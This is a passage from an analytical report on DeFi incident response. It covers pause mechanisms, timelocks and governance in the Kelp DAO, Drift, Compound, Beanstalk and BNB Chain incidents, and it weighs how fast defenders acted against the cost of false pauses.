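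The biggest uncertainty is why the first attempt failed. Hypernative writes that the attacker "tried again" at 20:52:23, and elsewhere discusses what would have followed if the first transaction had succeeded, so an earlier transaction must have failed. The pause prevented the theft if it was already in place by then. If the first transaction failed because of the attacker's own mistake, as at Saddle Finance, the pause only blocked a second try, and a more careful attacker might have succeeded. Hypernative's later account (2026) omits the first attempt and describes a single attack transaction against a locked protocol.

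It is also unclear which step the pause blocked. The January proposal and an 11 May post by Parallel (2026) list only the main contract and the bridging module as things Hypernative could pause. Parallel's current documentation, *Hypernative*, also lists savings vault deposits and withdrawals. Cooper Labs reports that it reworked the automated response with Hypernative during May, so the vault may have been added after the attack. If so, the 7 May pause would have worked by blocking a step after the one with the flaw.

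The $1.52 million at risk also needs more explanation. Even at 10% a year, 40 days of interest on 2,700 shares worth about a dollar each would be roughly $30. Most of the $1.52 million must have come from another step, probably the creation of new USDp, since the attacker's plan included sending USDp to another network, Base. The sum equals 39% of all the USDp in existence a week earlier. An attacker who tried to sell that much at once would probably have received well under a dollar per token.

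The transfer to Base gave the defence a second chance. Hypernative estimates that the transfer takes about four minutes, and pausing the bridging module during that time would have frozen the tokens in transit. According to Hypernative, Parallel's post-mortem judged that either this pause or the earlier one would have been enough. If so, there were about four minutes in which to pause the module, a margin that Balancer's pools did not have because each lost its money in a single transaction.

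The rescue window, as defined so far, lasted 57 days, but the attacker's preparation raised no alarm until the very end, when the attacker published the contract. A simple rule that alerted staff when a few wallets held nearly all of a vault's shares might have given them weeks to find the flaw. It would also have produced many false alarms, because small vaults often have only a few depositors, but an alert to a person is much less disruptive than a pause.

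### Who pays for a false pause

Hypernative quotes the head of Cooper Labs as preferring "a false pause we can investigate" to missing a real attack by a minute. That is reasonable for a developer, but users bear most of the harm from a false pause. When Balancer pauses a pool, traders have to go elsewhere and depositors stop earning fees, though they can still withdraw. When Parallel stops USDp from being created or destroyed, holders can't redeem their tokens with the protocol and have to sell to someone else at whatever price they can get. If the pause covers withdrawals from the savings vault, savers have to wait until it ends.

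A monitoring company has an incentive to pause too often. A missed theft is public and may drive customers away, while a brief false alarm at a small protocol will attract little attention. The two thresholds at Parallel partly address this, because weak evidence only alerts a person instead of triggering an automatic pause.

If one automatic pause in five is correct, roughly the share of LookAhead's live flags that were attacks, there are four false pauses for each correct one. If each correct pause saves $1.52 million, automatic pausing saves money overall as long as a false pause costs less than $380,000. A few hours without new USDp would surely cost Parallel's users less than that. A false pause at a large exchange might cost more, but the exchange also has more to lose in a theft. The estimate treats all users as one group, although the users harmed by false pauses may not be the ones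 whose deposits a correct pause protects.

Even a correct pause can lead users to withdraw their money. The supply of USDp fell by 25.9% in May, to about 2.86 million, which Cooper Labs attributes mainly to holders' worries after the failed exploit. About $1 million left the protocol, although the exploit had taken nothing. Part of this was surely a response to the flaw itself, which audits and formal verification had missed, rather than to the pause. But a false pause might also frighten users, at least until the team could show that nothing was wrong.

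Automatic pausing also creates a new way to attack a protocol. If a suspicious contract is enough to trigger a pause, anyone who learns what the detector looks for can publish such a contract and pause the protocol for the price of a transaction fee. A rival or a trader who has bet on the token's price falling might do this. The team could then raise the threshold and risk missing a real theft, or keep it and accept more interruptions. A multisig is harder to exploit this way because its keyholders can inspect the contract before pausing.

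This is one practical reason to hesitate before giving a program the role. Balancer's fear of coercion is another, and it applies to human pausers as well. Some users also chose these exchanges because nobody could turn them off. Balancer described its longer windows in 2024 as a shift away from "truly unstoppable pools". Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* lists a four-year window for the central contract in the third version of its exchange. A four-year window only postpones the problem. If version 6 pools still hold money in March 2028, they will be in the same position as version 5 pools were during the attack.

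An alternative is to limit how long each pause lasts. Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, has a contract called GateSeal that lets a named committee pause a fixed list of contracts for a fixed period. The committee's power also expires after a set date. This design reduces what a coerced or mistaken committee can do, since the contracts restart without anyone's permission. The risk is that they restart before anyone has fixed the flaw. According to Lido's documentation, its token holders may need longer than the fixed period to reach and carry out a decision.

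## Kelp DAO: a pause 46 minutes after the theft

At Balancer and Parallel, software raised the alarm and triggered the pause. At Kelp DAO in April 2026, the signers of a multisig wallet had to approve the pause, and by then the thief had been active for 46 minutes.

Kelp takes deposits of ether, stakes them and issues a token called rsETH in return. The token also circulates on about 20 networks besides Ethereum. When someone moves rsETH off Ethereum, a bridge contract locks the tokens there and issues copies on the other network. When the copies come back, the bridge destroys them and releases the originals. The contract on Ethereum cannot read data from the other networks, so it acts on messages about what happened there. Kelp used the messaging service LayerZero, and a single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, confirmed each message on most routes.

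BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) describes an attack that needed no flaw in any contract. The verifier read the ledger of Unichain, one of the other networks, from a set of servers. The attackers broke into two of these servers and flooded the rest with traffic until the verifier fell back on those two. The two servers then showed the verifier a transfer that had never happened, while everyone else still saw the true ledger.

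### 18 April 2026, minute by minute

Most of the times below come from *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), a timeline that combines ledger records with company statements. The time of Kelp's pause comes from The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The times of Aave's first freezes and Lido's pause come from Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* (2026).

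| Time (UTC) | Event | Since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:33:35 | The verifier approves the forged message | 2 minutes before |
| 17:35:35 | The bridge releases 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million | 0 |
| 17:37:23 | The thief starts splitting the tokens among seven wallets | 2 minutes |
| 17:43:47 | One of the wallets finishes borrowing 52,440 ether from the lender Aave | 8 minutes |
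| 18:21 | Kelp's emergency multisig pauses its core contracts | 46 minutes |
| 18:23:11 | Kelp blocks the wallet that first received the tokens | 48 minutes |
| 18:25:47 | The verifier approves a second forged message, for 40,000 rsETH | 50 minutes |
| 18:26 and 18:28 | Two attempts to collect those tokens fail | 51 and 53 minutes |
| 19:03 to 19:48 | Aave's freezes of rsETH take effect, market by market | 1.5 to 2.2 hours |
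| 20:33 | Lido stops deposits into its EarnETH vault | 3 hours |
| 19 April, 02:28 | Aave freezes wrapped ether | 9 hours |
| 21 April, 03:35 | Arbitrum's Security Council takes the thief's ether on that network | 58 hours |

The theft was a single atomic transaction. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, the bridge held 116,723 rsETH one block before the theft and 223 after it.

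Kelp did, however, have exactly two minutes before the theft in which to stop it. The forged message was numbered 308, and the verifier's approval of it appeared on Ethereum's public ledger at 17:33:35, when Unichain had sent only 307 messages on that route. A program comparing the two counters could have spotted the mismatch, and if Kelp had given it the power to pause the bridge, a response like the 22-second one worked through earlier would have fitted easily into those two minutes. The claim was also far larger than any genuine transfer on that route. SQD's *The KelpDAO rsETH bridge exploit, reproduced from onchain data* (2026) found that the largest had been 1,000 rsETH. A cap of ten times that amount would have limited the first loss to about $25 million.

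Kelp's statements give no time for its first alert, so it's impossible to divide the 46 minutes between detection and containment.

### What the pause saved

The first theft left the bridge almost empty, but the thief refilled it before trying to take another 40,000 rsETH. To borrow on Arbitrum, another network, the thief sent about 39,700 of the stolen tokens through Kelp's bridge, which locked them on Ethereum again and issued copies on Arbitrum. The second forged message would have released roughly the same tokens again, leaving the copies without backing. Aave had already accepted most of those copies as collateral.

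So the second loss would have been real. Kelp values it at about $95 million. The Block puts it at roughly $100 million, which would have brought the total to $391 million. By either estimate, the response saved about a quarter of what the thief would otherwise have taken.

The Block credits the 18:21 pause for this, but the transaction failed with an error that the recipient's wallet could not receive transfers. Kelp had blocked that wallet at 18:23:11, less than three and a half minutes before the first attempt. Blocking one wallet would not have stopped the thief from addressing the next message to a new one, and the verifier was still approving forgeries at 18:25. The general pause also covered the rsETH token, so it might have stopped a transfer to a new wallet, but only if Kelp's developers had put the pause check in the function that moves tokens.

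It is fair to call the pause a success. Kelp's keyholders acted before they could have known the cause, and minutes later the pause blocked an attempt to steal a very large sum. But it came 46 minutes after a theft three times as large. Luck also played a part. The first theft left so little in the bridge that a second had to wait until the bridge refilled, which is probably why Kelp had 50 minutes to prepare.

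Kelp could also have frozen the first haul by blocking the wallet that received it, where all 116,500 rsETH sat untouched for 108 seconds. By the time Kelp blocked that wallet, it had been empty for about 40 minutes.

### The stolen tokens become loans

Selling so much rsETH at once would have crashed its price (Galaxy Research, 2026), so the thief mostly borrowed against it instead. Aave, which lends from shared pools, let borrowers take up to 93% of their rsETH's value in ether. Its price feed tracked the normal exchange rate between rsETH and ether and could not reflect the bridge's loss of reserves, so Aave's contracts treated the stolen tokens as good collateral.

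One wallet deposited a single rsETH at 17:38:47, apparently as a test, and then 52,999 more. In all, the thief deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave on Ethereum and Arbitrum, borrowed about $193 million and abandoned the collateral. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026) puts the total borrowed at about $236 million, including smaller loans from two other lenders, Compound and Euler, and reports that the thief borrowed all of it before Kelp's pause.

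The pause could not recover the stolen funds because Kelp controls rsETH, and the thief now held ether, having left the rsETH with the lenders. Making those tokens worthless would have increased the losses of Aave's depositors without affecting the thief. Aave estimated its bad debt (loans that the collateral no longer covers) at $123.7 million if Kelp spread the shortfall over all rsETH holders, and at $230.1 million if Kelp confined it to the copies on other networks.

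### Aave's two freezes

Aave's guardian is a multisig that needs approval from five of its nine keyholders. Aave's first statement, *rsETH incident* (2026), dates the start of the freezes to 18:52, and Lido's review shows the first one on the ledger at 19:03. A freeze at Aave blocks new deposits of an asset and new loans, but leaves existing loans in place. The thief's loans were already in place, so the freeze stopped none of them. It did stop ordinary holders of doubtful rsETH from depositing it and borrowing against it, which many would have had good reason to try.

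Kelp's pause had been on the public ledger for half an hour before Aave began to act, and Kelp made no public statement until 20:10. Aave could in principle have programmed its contracts to refuse rsETH whenever Kelp paused it. Commenters under Aave's statement proposed capping how much anyone could borrow in a given period, which would have been more useful here because the thief had finished by the time Kelp paused.

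Meanwhile, Aave's other depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The wrapped ether (ether in the form of a standard token) available for withdrawal from Aave's main Ethereum market fell from $689 million at 17:00 to $1.5 million at 19:00. The thief borrowed about $122 million from that market, so most of the rest must have gone to people with no part in the theft. Depositors who were too late to withdraw borrowed stablecoins against their stuck deposits, and the stablecoin pools began to empty too.

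Aave's guardian then froze wrapped ether itself in six markets, three of them on networks where the thief had never deposited anything. Aave's report dates the freeze to around 02:00 on 20 April, while Glassnode dates it to 02:28 on 19 April. The order of posts in Aave's forum supports the earlier date, because a reply by Pablo (2026) in *rsETH incident*, timestamped 11:35 on 19 April, comes after the announcement of the freeze.

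This second freeze probably did little good. Aave had already stopped people from depositing rsETH on other networks and taking out ether the evening before, though BlockSec calls the freeze the only way to cap the damage from such deposits. Aave gives a better reason, which is that the freeze kept depositors from borrowing stablecoins against ether and so spreading the shortage. But one of the two main stablecoin pools was almost empty before the freeze, and the other emptied within three hours of it. The freeze also blocked new deposits of ether, the main way the ether pool could have refilled. Aave reopened its main Ethereum market to deposits on 21 April.

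### How Arbitrum took back 30,766 ether

Two days after the theft, the thief still had 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, in one account on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council can replace the network's core contracts immediately if nine of its twelve members sign. It used that power to move the ether without the account's key.

According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a message in another account's name. It sent one in the thief's name, moving the ether to an address from which only a later decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, and then restored the original contract. These steps ran as one atomic action, so nobody else could use the altered contract. The ledger shows that this happened at 03:35 UTC on 21 April, which was the evening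 of 20 April in US Eastern time, although Arbitrum's statement says 11:26 p.m. Eastern on the 21st.

The council's action was the slowest of the responses and the only emergency action that recovered ether the thief had already borrowed. It took about 29% of the thief's ether, and it worked because the thief had not yet moved that ether. The thief held another 75,700 ether on Ethereum, which has no such council. Galaxy Research reports that the thief began moving it immediately after the council acted, and by the next day about 50,000 had gone, or was on its way, to 103 new addresses.

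The same technique would work on any account on Arbitrum. BlockSec notes that governance norms limit the council's power but the code does not. Several commenters under Arbitrum's statement thanked the council but asked it to publish rules for when it may do this again.

### Twenty-seven days to reopen a vault

Lido's EarnETH vault invests its depositors' ether. It had put about 113,200 rsETH into Aave as collateral and borrowed about 111,100 wrapped ether against it, a common way to earn staking rewards on borrowed money as well as one's own. In a severe scenario, Lido thought it could lose up to 9,000 ether, about $21 million at the time.

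Lido's team learned of the theft at 18:53 from someone outside the company, 78 minutes after it happened. The team took another 100 minutes to stop deposits in the contract. Lido considers the first delay a failure and now plans to monitor the supply of such tokens directly.

Lido also stopped withdrawals, because it needed a price for the vault's rsETH to pay out depositors and nobody knew what that price should be, rather than to stop the thief. If Lido set the price too high, the first people to leave would take money from those who stayed, and if it set the price too low, those leaving would lose money they might otherwise have got back. Lido couldn't sell the rsETH either, because Aave had frozen the markets and there were hardly any buyers. The vault reopened on 15 May, after 27 days. A pause with a short fixed limit, like the one in Lido's own GateSeal, could have reopened the vault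 before the price was known.

While it waited, the vault paid more interest on other loans than the collateral earned. It lost 143.98 ether, roughly $336,000 at the price Lido used, compared with the 400 to 600 ether Lido had feared. Lido's treasury covered this loss and gave another 2,500 ether to a wider relief fund, so depositors got all their money back. The loss came from being stuck in frozen markets. Separately, the pause kept depositors from using their money for four weeks, and Lido puts no figure on that.

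Kelp's pause also affected people who were not involved in the theft. It covered the contracts that handle ordinary deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, although Kelp (2026) said on 19 April that the deposits behind rsETH there were intact. *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* lists more than 30 affected protocols, many of which had no rsETH and stopped their own LayerZero bridges as a precaution. Some bridges reopened quickly, but others were still closed four days later.

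Restarting took more than a multisig's signatures. A relief effort led by Aave raised over $300 million to replace the missing rsETH, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* (2026). Aave also had to liquidate the thief's abandoned positions. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) reports that Aave first needed a governance process to change the price its contracts used for rsETH, and the liquidation went through only on 6 May. Kelp began requiring four verifiers, rather than one, to approve each message. It planned to refill the bridge over two weeks and to reopen withdrawals about a day after the first instalment, which arrived on 13 May.

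The ether on Arbitrum was harder to release. LayerZero had attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, and on 1 May people holding old court judgments against North Korea obtained an order that stopped Arbitrum from handing the ether to the relief effort. The court later let Arbitrum transfer it to Aave but barred Aave from selling or moving it without permission. Coin Insider reported that the dispute was still open when Kelp finished refilling the bridge.

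## Drift, Compound and Beanstalk: what timelocks prevent and what they delay

Arbitrum's Security Council could replace its network's core contracts without delay, and it used that power to take back stolen ether. Drift, a trading and lending protocol on Solana, also had a Security Council that could act without delay. On 1 April 2026 a thief took control of Drift through that council and removed about $285 million in roughly twelve minutes. A timelock would have delayed the takeover and made it publicly visible before it took effect. But timelocks also delay repairs. In 2021 Compound, a lender on Ethereum, had to leave a known fault running for nine days.

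### From proposal to execution

Compound's contracts accept changes to their code and settings only from a timelock contract. According to Compound's documentation, an account that controls at least 25,000 votes in COMP, the protocol's voting token, can propose a change by submitting the exact function calls it would make. Two days of review follow, then three days of voting. If a majority and at least 400,000 votes support the proposal, anyone can place it in the timelock's queue. Two days later anyone can execute it, and the timelock makes the listed calls. The process takes at least a week.

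The proposer can cancel at any time before execution. Under these rules, anyone else can cancel only if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000. So a user who spots something wrong in an approved proposal normally can't stop it, but can withdraw their funds before it takes effect. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the timelock, presented the two-day delay mainly as a chance for users to leave if the administrators turned malicious or lost control of their accounts.

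If nobody watching the queue recognises a malicious change, it takes effect two days later. Cancelling the change protects every user, so it is much better than relying on users to withdraw their funds. Withdrawing helps only those who hear the news in time, and a lender that has lent out most of its deposits can't repay everyone at once, as Aave's depositors discovered after the Kelp theft.

### How Drift lost control in one second

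Drift's Security Council, a multisig, held the administrator role, which let it accept new tokens as collateral, choose their price sources and change withdrawal limits. On 27 March 2026, after a change of members, Drift moved the council to a new multisig in which any two of five members could approve a change, with no delay before it took effect. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) describes the move as eliminating a delay that would have given defenders time to intervene. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) also reports that there was no delay at the time of the attack, but does not mention an earlier delay.

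The attacker misled two council members into approving a transfer of the administrator role. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about a minute, so the attacker would have had to use each approval almost immediately. But Solana also offers a "durable nonce", meant for people who sign on an offline device or want to submit a transaction later. A transaction signed this way doesn't expire, and the signer can't take the approval back unless whoever controls a separate account on the ledger updates that account.

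According to BlockSec, the attacker had approvals from two members by 23 March. The move to the new multisig replaced the signers and unintentionally cancelled those approvals, but this gained Drift only a few days. By 30 March, the attacker had enough approvals under the new arrangement.

According to QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026), one transaction created the takeover proposal and recorded the first approval at 16:05:18 UTC on 1 April. One second later, another transaction added the remaining approval and executed the proposal atomically.

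c4lvin (2026) explains in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* that the attacker then needed only one more transaction to remove Drift's safeguards. It made a nearly worthless token acceptable as collateral at its full stated value, took the token's price from a source the attacker controlled, and raised the withdrawal limits on the main assets to about 500 trillion. Drift's limits gave no protection because the attacker could change them at will.

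According to BlockSec, the attacker deposited the worthless token and borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about twelve minutes. TRM Labs and QuillAudits also report about twelve minutes, though SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Drain $285 Million From Drift in 10 Seconds* gives a much shorter time. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the loss at $295.4 million, rather than $285.3 million. Almost all of the difference is 125,000 SOL, Solana's own currency, which appears in Drift's list of stolen assets but not in QuillAudits'.

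Drift warned its users at around 18:10 and paused the protocol at 18:31:47, almost two and a half hours after the takeover. Assets worth about $3.8 million remained, apart from an insurance fund that the attacker did not touch. Only a very fast pause would have helped. If the money left at a steady rate, Drift lost about $24 million a minute, and it would have lost $119 million even if it had paused five minutes after the first withdrawal.

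### What two days would have changed

c4lvin recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for a change of administrator or a new collateral market. With such a delay, the takeover could not have happened before the afternoon of 3 April. The attacker would have gained little by collecting approvals in advance, because in the multisig software that Drift used the delay begins only when a proposal has enough approvals, according to Squads' *Time-locks*. Squads' *Cancel a proposal that is stale, or of approved status* says that members with voting rights can cancel a proposal even after its approval. Three of Drift's five members had not approved this one.

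They would probably have stopped it if they had noticed it. But Drift took about two hours to warn users of a theft of nearly all their deposits, and an unexpected entry in a queue is much easier to miss. The delay would have needed an automatic alert. QuillAudits argues that its monitoring would have detected the unusual accounts linked to council members days before the attack. That is possible, but QuillAudits sells the monitoring, and such accounts also have ordinary uses.

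A delay gives people time to find a bad change that the signers have just approved. Approvals also need an expiry date, so that no one can use an approval the signers gave long ago and have forgotten. Chainlink's *Timelock Proposal*, a format for submitting delayed changes, includes a waiting period and a date after which an unexecuted proposal becomes invalid. Drift decided to adopt timelocks with alerts for critical changes and to disable durable nonces for all signers. In June it was still preparing to reopen.

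Other companies stopped a little of the money as it left. Wormhole, a bridge service, delayed two transfers until late July, and Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, froze three more. At prices on the day of the theft, the five transfers were worth about $8.6 million, or 3% of the loss. c4lvin criticises Circle for not freezing its transfer service in the first hours, when large sums passed through it.

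### Nine days to repair Compound

Compound paid its depositors and borrowers rewards in COMP. Proposal 62 was meant to let governance set separate reward rates for the two groups. According to Tally's governance newsletter, several community members had checked the proposal. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021. Within hours it was clear that a bug let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

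A bug in Compound put COMP rewards at risk of being wrongly distributed, though users' deposits were safe. In The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021), Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that there were no administrative controls to disable the distribution and that any change would take seven days.

Compound had a pause guardian that could stop new deposits, new loans, transfers of the tokens that represent deposits, and liquidations, in which others repay a risky loan and take some of the borrower's collateral. The guardian could not pause reward claims, so it could not stop the payments that were causing the loss.

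Leshner first estimated that the bug could release at most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, because that was all the faulty contract held. Users had already claimed about 168,000. The estimate was too low because more COMP kept flowing into the contract from a reserve. Tally later put the amount at risk at about 480,000.

Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that by 14 October users had returned 163,000 of the COMP they had wrongly claimed and still held about 200,000. Another 130,000 had by then remained in the contract. Tally valued a slightly lower estimate of the missing tokens, 190,000 COMP, at around $60 million.

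Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP in total, so some 195,000 must have left after the first evening, when Compound Labs already knew about the problem. A switch that stopped reward claims that night would have kept more than half of the wrongly claimed COMP in the protocol.

Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would have paused rewards while developers worked on a proper fix. It won the vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that claimed COMP automatically. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without this side effect and took effect on 8 October. The governance process accounted for at least seven of the nine days between the fault's appearance and the fix.

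The delay had not helped anyone find the bug beforehand, either, although Proposal 62 had been open to inspection for a week and people who wanted Compound to succeed had read it. Once the proposal took effect, the timelock prevented quick changes to the faulty version, just as it had for the previous one.

Compound Digest mentions a suggestion from the forum to add a mechanism for reversing a flawed proposal's changes. This would be safer than allowing new code without a delay, since the old version would already have been in use. But if the latest change had fixed a security flaw, a rollback would bring the flaw back.

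### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Tally also raised the idea of an emergency vote with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk, an Ethereum protocol that issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, had such a vote. According to Halborn's *Explained The Beanstalk Hack April 2022*, two thirds of the voting power could approve a proposal and put it into effect after 24 hours through a function called emergencyCommit.

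The attacker first deposited enough of Beanstalk's tokens to be allowed to make a proposal, as CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* recounts. The proposal would transfer the protocol's assets to the attacker. After the 24 hours had passed, the attacker did the following in one atomic transaction on 17 April 2022:

1. Borrow more than $1 billion in flash loans.
2. Use the borrowed money to acquire over two thirds of the voting power.
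3. Call emergencyCommit, which counted the votes and executed the proposal.
4. Repay the loans.

The weakness was how the contract counted votes. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that emergencyCommit used the voting power each account held when it was called, so the attacker needed a majority for only part of one transaction and could fund it with a flash loan. Omniscia, a security company that had audited Beanstalk, gave the same diagnosis and said the code in use differed from the code it had audited. Beanstalk's developers disputed Omniscia's account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

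Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports the theft of about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. Halborn and CertiK give total losses of $181 million and $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. These totals presumably include the pre-attack value of Beanstalk's own tokens.

Beanstalk's 24-hour wait began when a proposal was submitted, whereas a timelock begins when it is approved. Voters could approve a proposal at the end of the wait and execute it in the same transaction, so no time passed between the decision and its effect. The malicious proposal had very little support during the wait, so observers could have recognised the threat only by reading its code.

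Compound's process would have blocked this attack. It records voting power when the review period ends, and its contract can look up votes only for a completed block. A flash loan is repaid before the block is complete, so the attacker would have had no votes. Even if the attacker had won the vote, the proposal would have waited another two days, giving users a chance to withdraw.

Neither protection stops someone who buys votes and keeps them. In 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy used COMP worth about $4.5 million to help pass a proposal that would have moved $24 million of COMP into a vault the group controlled. The proposal won with 52% of the vote, and the two sides then reached a settlement, as Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* reports.

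### Delay new powers and let restrictions act at once

| Change | Effect | Wait between approval and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: new administrator | Gives someone new powers | None |
| Drift: higher withdrawal limits | Removes a restriction | None |
| Compound: stop reward payments (Proposal 63) | Adds a restriction | Two days, after five days of review and voting |
| Beanstalk: send out the protocol's assets | Moves assets | None |

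The more dangerous changes should have had the longer wait. Instead, Drift and Beanstalk let changes that could cost users everything take effect at once, while Compound required a week's wait for a change that would only have stopped payments.

A better rule is to delay changes that add powers, remove restrictions or move assets, and to let changes that only restrict take effect immediately. Delaying a harmless upgrade makes users wait two days, but if a malicious upgrade takes effect at once, they may never get their money back. A mistaken restriction usually loses the protocol some business until somebody lifts it, but if a necessary restriction takes effect a week late, the assets it was meant to protect may already be gone.

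Compound had adopted much of this rule in 2019. OpenZeppelin noted that the new timelock would keep honest administrators from reacting quickly to a bug, which is why Compound added the pause guardian at the same time. The guardian could also lift a pause in the first version, but Compound removed that power during the audit, so that only the administrator, acting through the timelock, could restart a function. The guardian can't stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans. Gauntlet's *Guide to Protocol Risk Controls* describes the same arrangement at other protocols that adopted Compound's governance contracts.

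The 2021 fault exposed a gap in how Compound applied the rule, because its guardian could not stop reward claims. Giving it that ability would have allowed it to halt the claims that evening without letting it take any COMP.

### Restrictions that do harm

The simplest objection is that a restriction may be hard to undo. Compound's guardian cannot lift a pause, so reopening requires a vote and a timelock. This blocks new loans for at least a week, even if the alarm is found to be false within an hour. That delay is reasonable for a rare pause that a person decides on, but much harder to accept for automatic pauses.

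Restricting one person can also free another from an obligation. OpenZeppelin raised this problem about pausing liquidations. Suppose a borrower has $100 of collateral and a loan of $75. If the collateral falls to $60 while liquidations are paused, the borrower can abandon the loan and leave the protocol $15 short. A dishonest guardian could make risky bets with borrowed money and pause liquidations whenever the bets went badly. Compound still let the guardian pause liquidations, because attackers might exploit a bug in that function too. That choice is defensible, but because the pause also benefits borrowers, it would be safer if it expired after a short time.

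Proposal 63 shows how a stop in one protocol can affect users of another. Some services claimed COMP as one step of a larger atomic transaction, so a failed claim would have undone the other steps too. Some voters opposed the proposal because they cared more about keeping these services running than about the COMP still at risk. A better switch would have let the claim succeed but pay nothing, so that the other steps could continue. OpenZeppelin warned of a related danger in 2019. If one Compound deposit token were used as the basis for another, a pause on transfers could block withdrawals. Developers have to check what else depends on a function before they can call a pause harmless.

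The Drift theft hurt people who had never used the protocol. About two hours after the attack, the Korean exchanges Upbit and Bithumb stopped deposits and withdrawals of Drift's own token, c4lvin reports. The exchanges left trading open, but traders could no longer bring in cheaper tokens from elsewhere to keep the price in line. On Bithumb, the price doubled from 98 to 195 won in about two hours while the world price was falling. At the peak, buyers there paid roughly two and a half times the world price.

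Lengthening a delay can be dangerous, even though it seems purely restrictive. OpenZeppelin warned that a mistake in a proposal could set Compound's delay so high that nobody could use the timelock again, and Compound responded by capping the delay at 30 days. Without a cap, any correction would have to wait out the mistaken delay. Compound also hard-coded a minimum delay, whereas a new multisig at Drift could start with none.

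Whoever can cancel proposals has to decide which ones are malicious. Humpy's proposal had won a vote under Compound's own rules, but many in the community saw it as an attack. Compound later gave its community multisig the power to cancel malicious proposals, and governance has to renew that power periodically, according to a proposal on Tally. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) lists the same multisig as pause guardian. Its keyholders can therefore block a change or stop new loans, but neither role lets them pass a change themselves.

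But they could try to keep their position by cancelling every proposal to replace them. Periodic renewal addresses this, because their power to cancel lapses unless governance extends it. OpenZeppelin had found a similar flaw in the original pause guardian, which could interfere with the appointment of its successor. Compound fixed that by letting only the administrator choose the guardian.

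## BNB Chain, Sui and Cosmos Hub: stopping a whole network

Validators can stop everything on their network, whereas the keyholders at Kelp and Drift could stop only the contracts that gave them that power. No transaction takes effect until validators accept it, so they don't need a pause function in the attacked contract. They could act even where that function had expired, as it had in Balancer's older pools.

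### How many validators it takes

On Cosmos Hub and Sui, a transaction becomes final only when validators with more than two thirds of the stake (the money put up as security) have signed for it. If validators with a third of the stake switch off, the rest can't reach that majority and the network stops. In 2022, BNB Chain's validators took turns producing blocks, and a rule kept any of them from going too often, so roughly half had to switch off to stop the network.

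Restarting a network is harder than stopping it, since validators holding more than two thirds of the stake must be running compatible software again. A bug stopped Cosmos Hub for about four hours in June 2024. Developers soon had a fix, but CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable* reports that the network was still down when 55% of validators had installed it.

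Validators can also keep the network running and refuse transactions from chosen addresses. On Sui, validators with a third of the stake are again enough, because a transaction they won't sign can't get the required signatures from two thirds of the stake. On Ethereum, a validator who refuses only delays the thief until a validator who accepts the transaction proposes a block. To freeze an address there, validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contain its transactions. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks, of which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

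A full halt blocks the defenders too. Nobody can send a pause or a rescue transaction, and borrowers can't add collateral if prices fall in the meantime.

### BNB Chain contacts its validators one by one

On 6 October 2022 an attacker took two million BNB, the currency of BNB Chain (then better known as Binance Smart Chain), from the network's main bridge. The tokens were worth $560 million to $570 million. Unlike at Kelp, the fault was in the bridge's own code, which accepted forged proofs, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022).

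Fortune's *Binance Smart Chain halts after exploit* (2022) quotes Changpeng Zhao, head of the exchange Binance, as saying that "we" had asked all validators to suspend the network. BNB Chain (2022) said the next day that this had meant contacting them one by one. The network had 26 active validators and 44 in total, in different time zones, which delayed the halt. BNB Chain's statement doesn't give the time of the halt, but The Block puts the theft at around 6 p.m. in New York and Fortune reports that the network stopped that evening, so the response took at most six hours. BNB Chain announced the restart at 2:53 a.m.

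By then, $127 million had gone to Ethereum and four other networks, while $429 million was still on BNB Chain, according to SlowMist, a security company cited by The Block. Other early estimates of the loss were lower. CoinDesk (2022) reports that Zhao put it at about $100 million, of which $7 million had already been frozen. BNB Chain first put it at $70 million to $80 million.

The $429 million overstates what the halt saved. Zhao described the tokens as "extra BNB", and nobody could have sold so many at once without crashing the price. Blockworks' *Binance’s Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* reports that the attacker moved funds out through a bridge called Stargate. Stargate pays out from stocks of tokens on the destination network, so the attacker could take only what those stocks held. Still, more than $100 million had probably left within hours, and the attacker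 had no reason to stop there.

A halt by itself only postpones the theft, because the attacker still has the key when the network restarts. BNB Chain therefore wrote a blacklist of addresses into the network's software, according to Elem and Talmon. In its statement, BNB Chain promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds, but the network was already running again and the voting function needed several more days. Validators presumably blocked the addresses before asking for approval.

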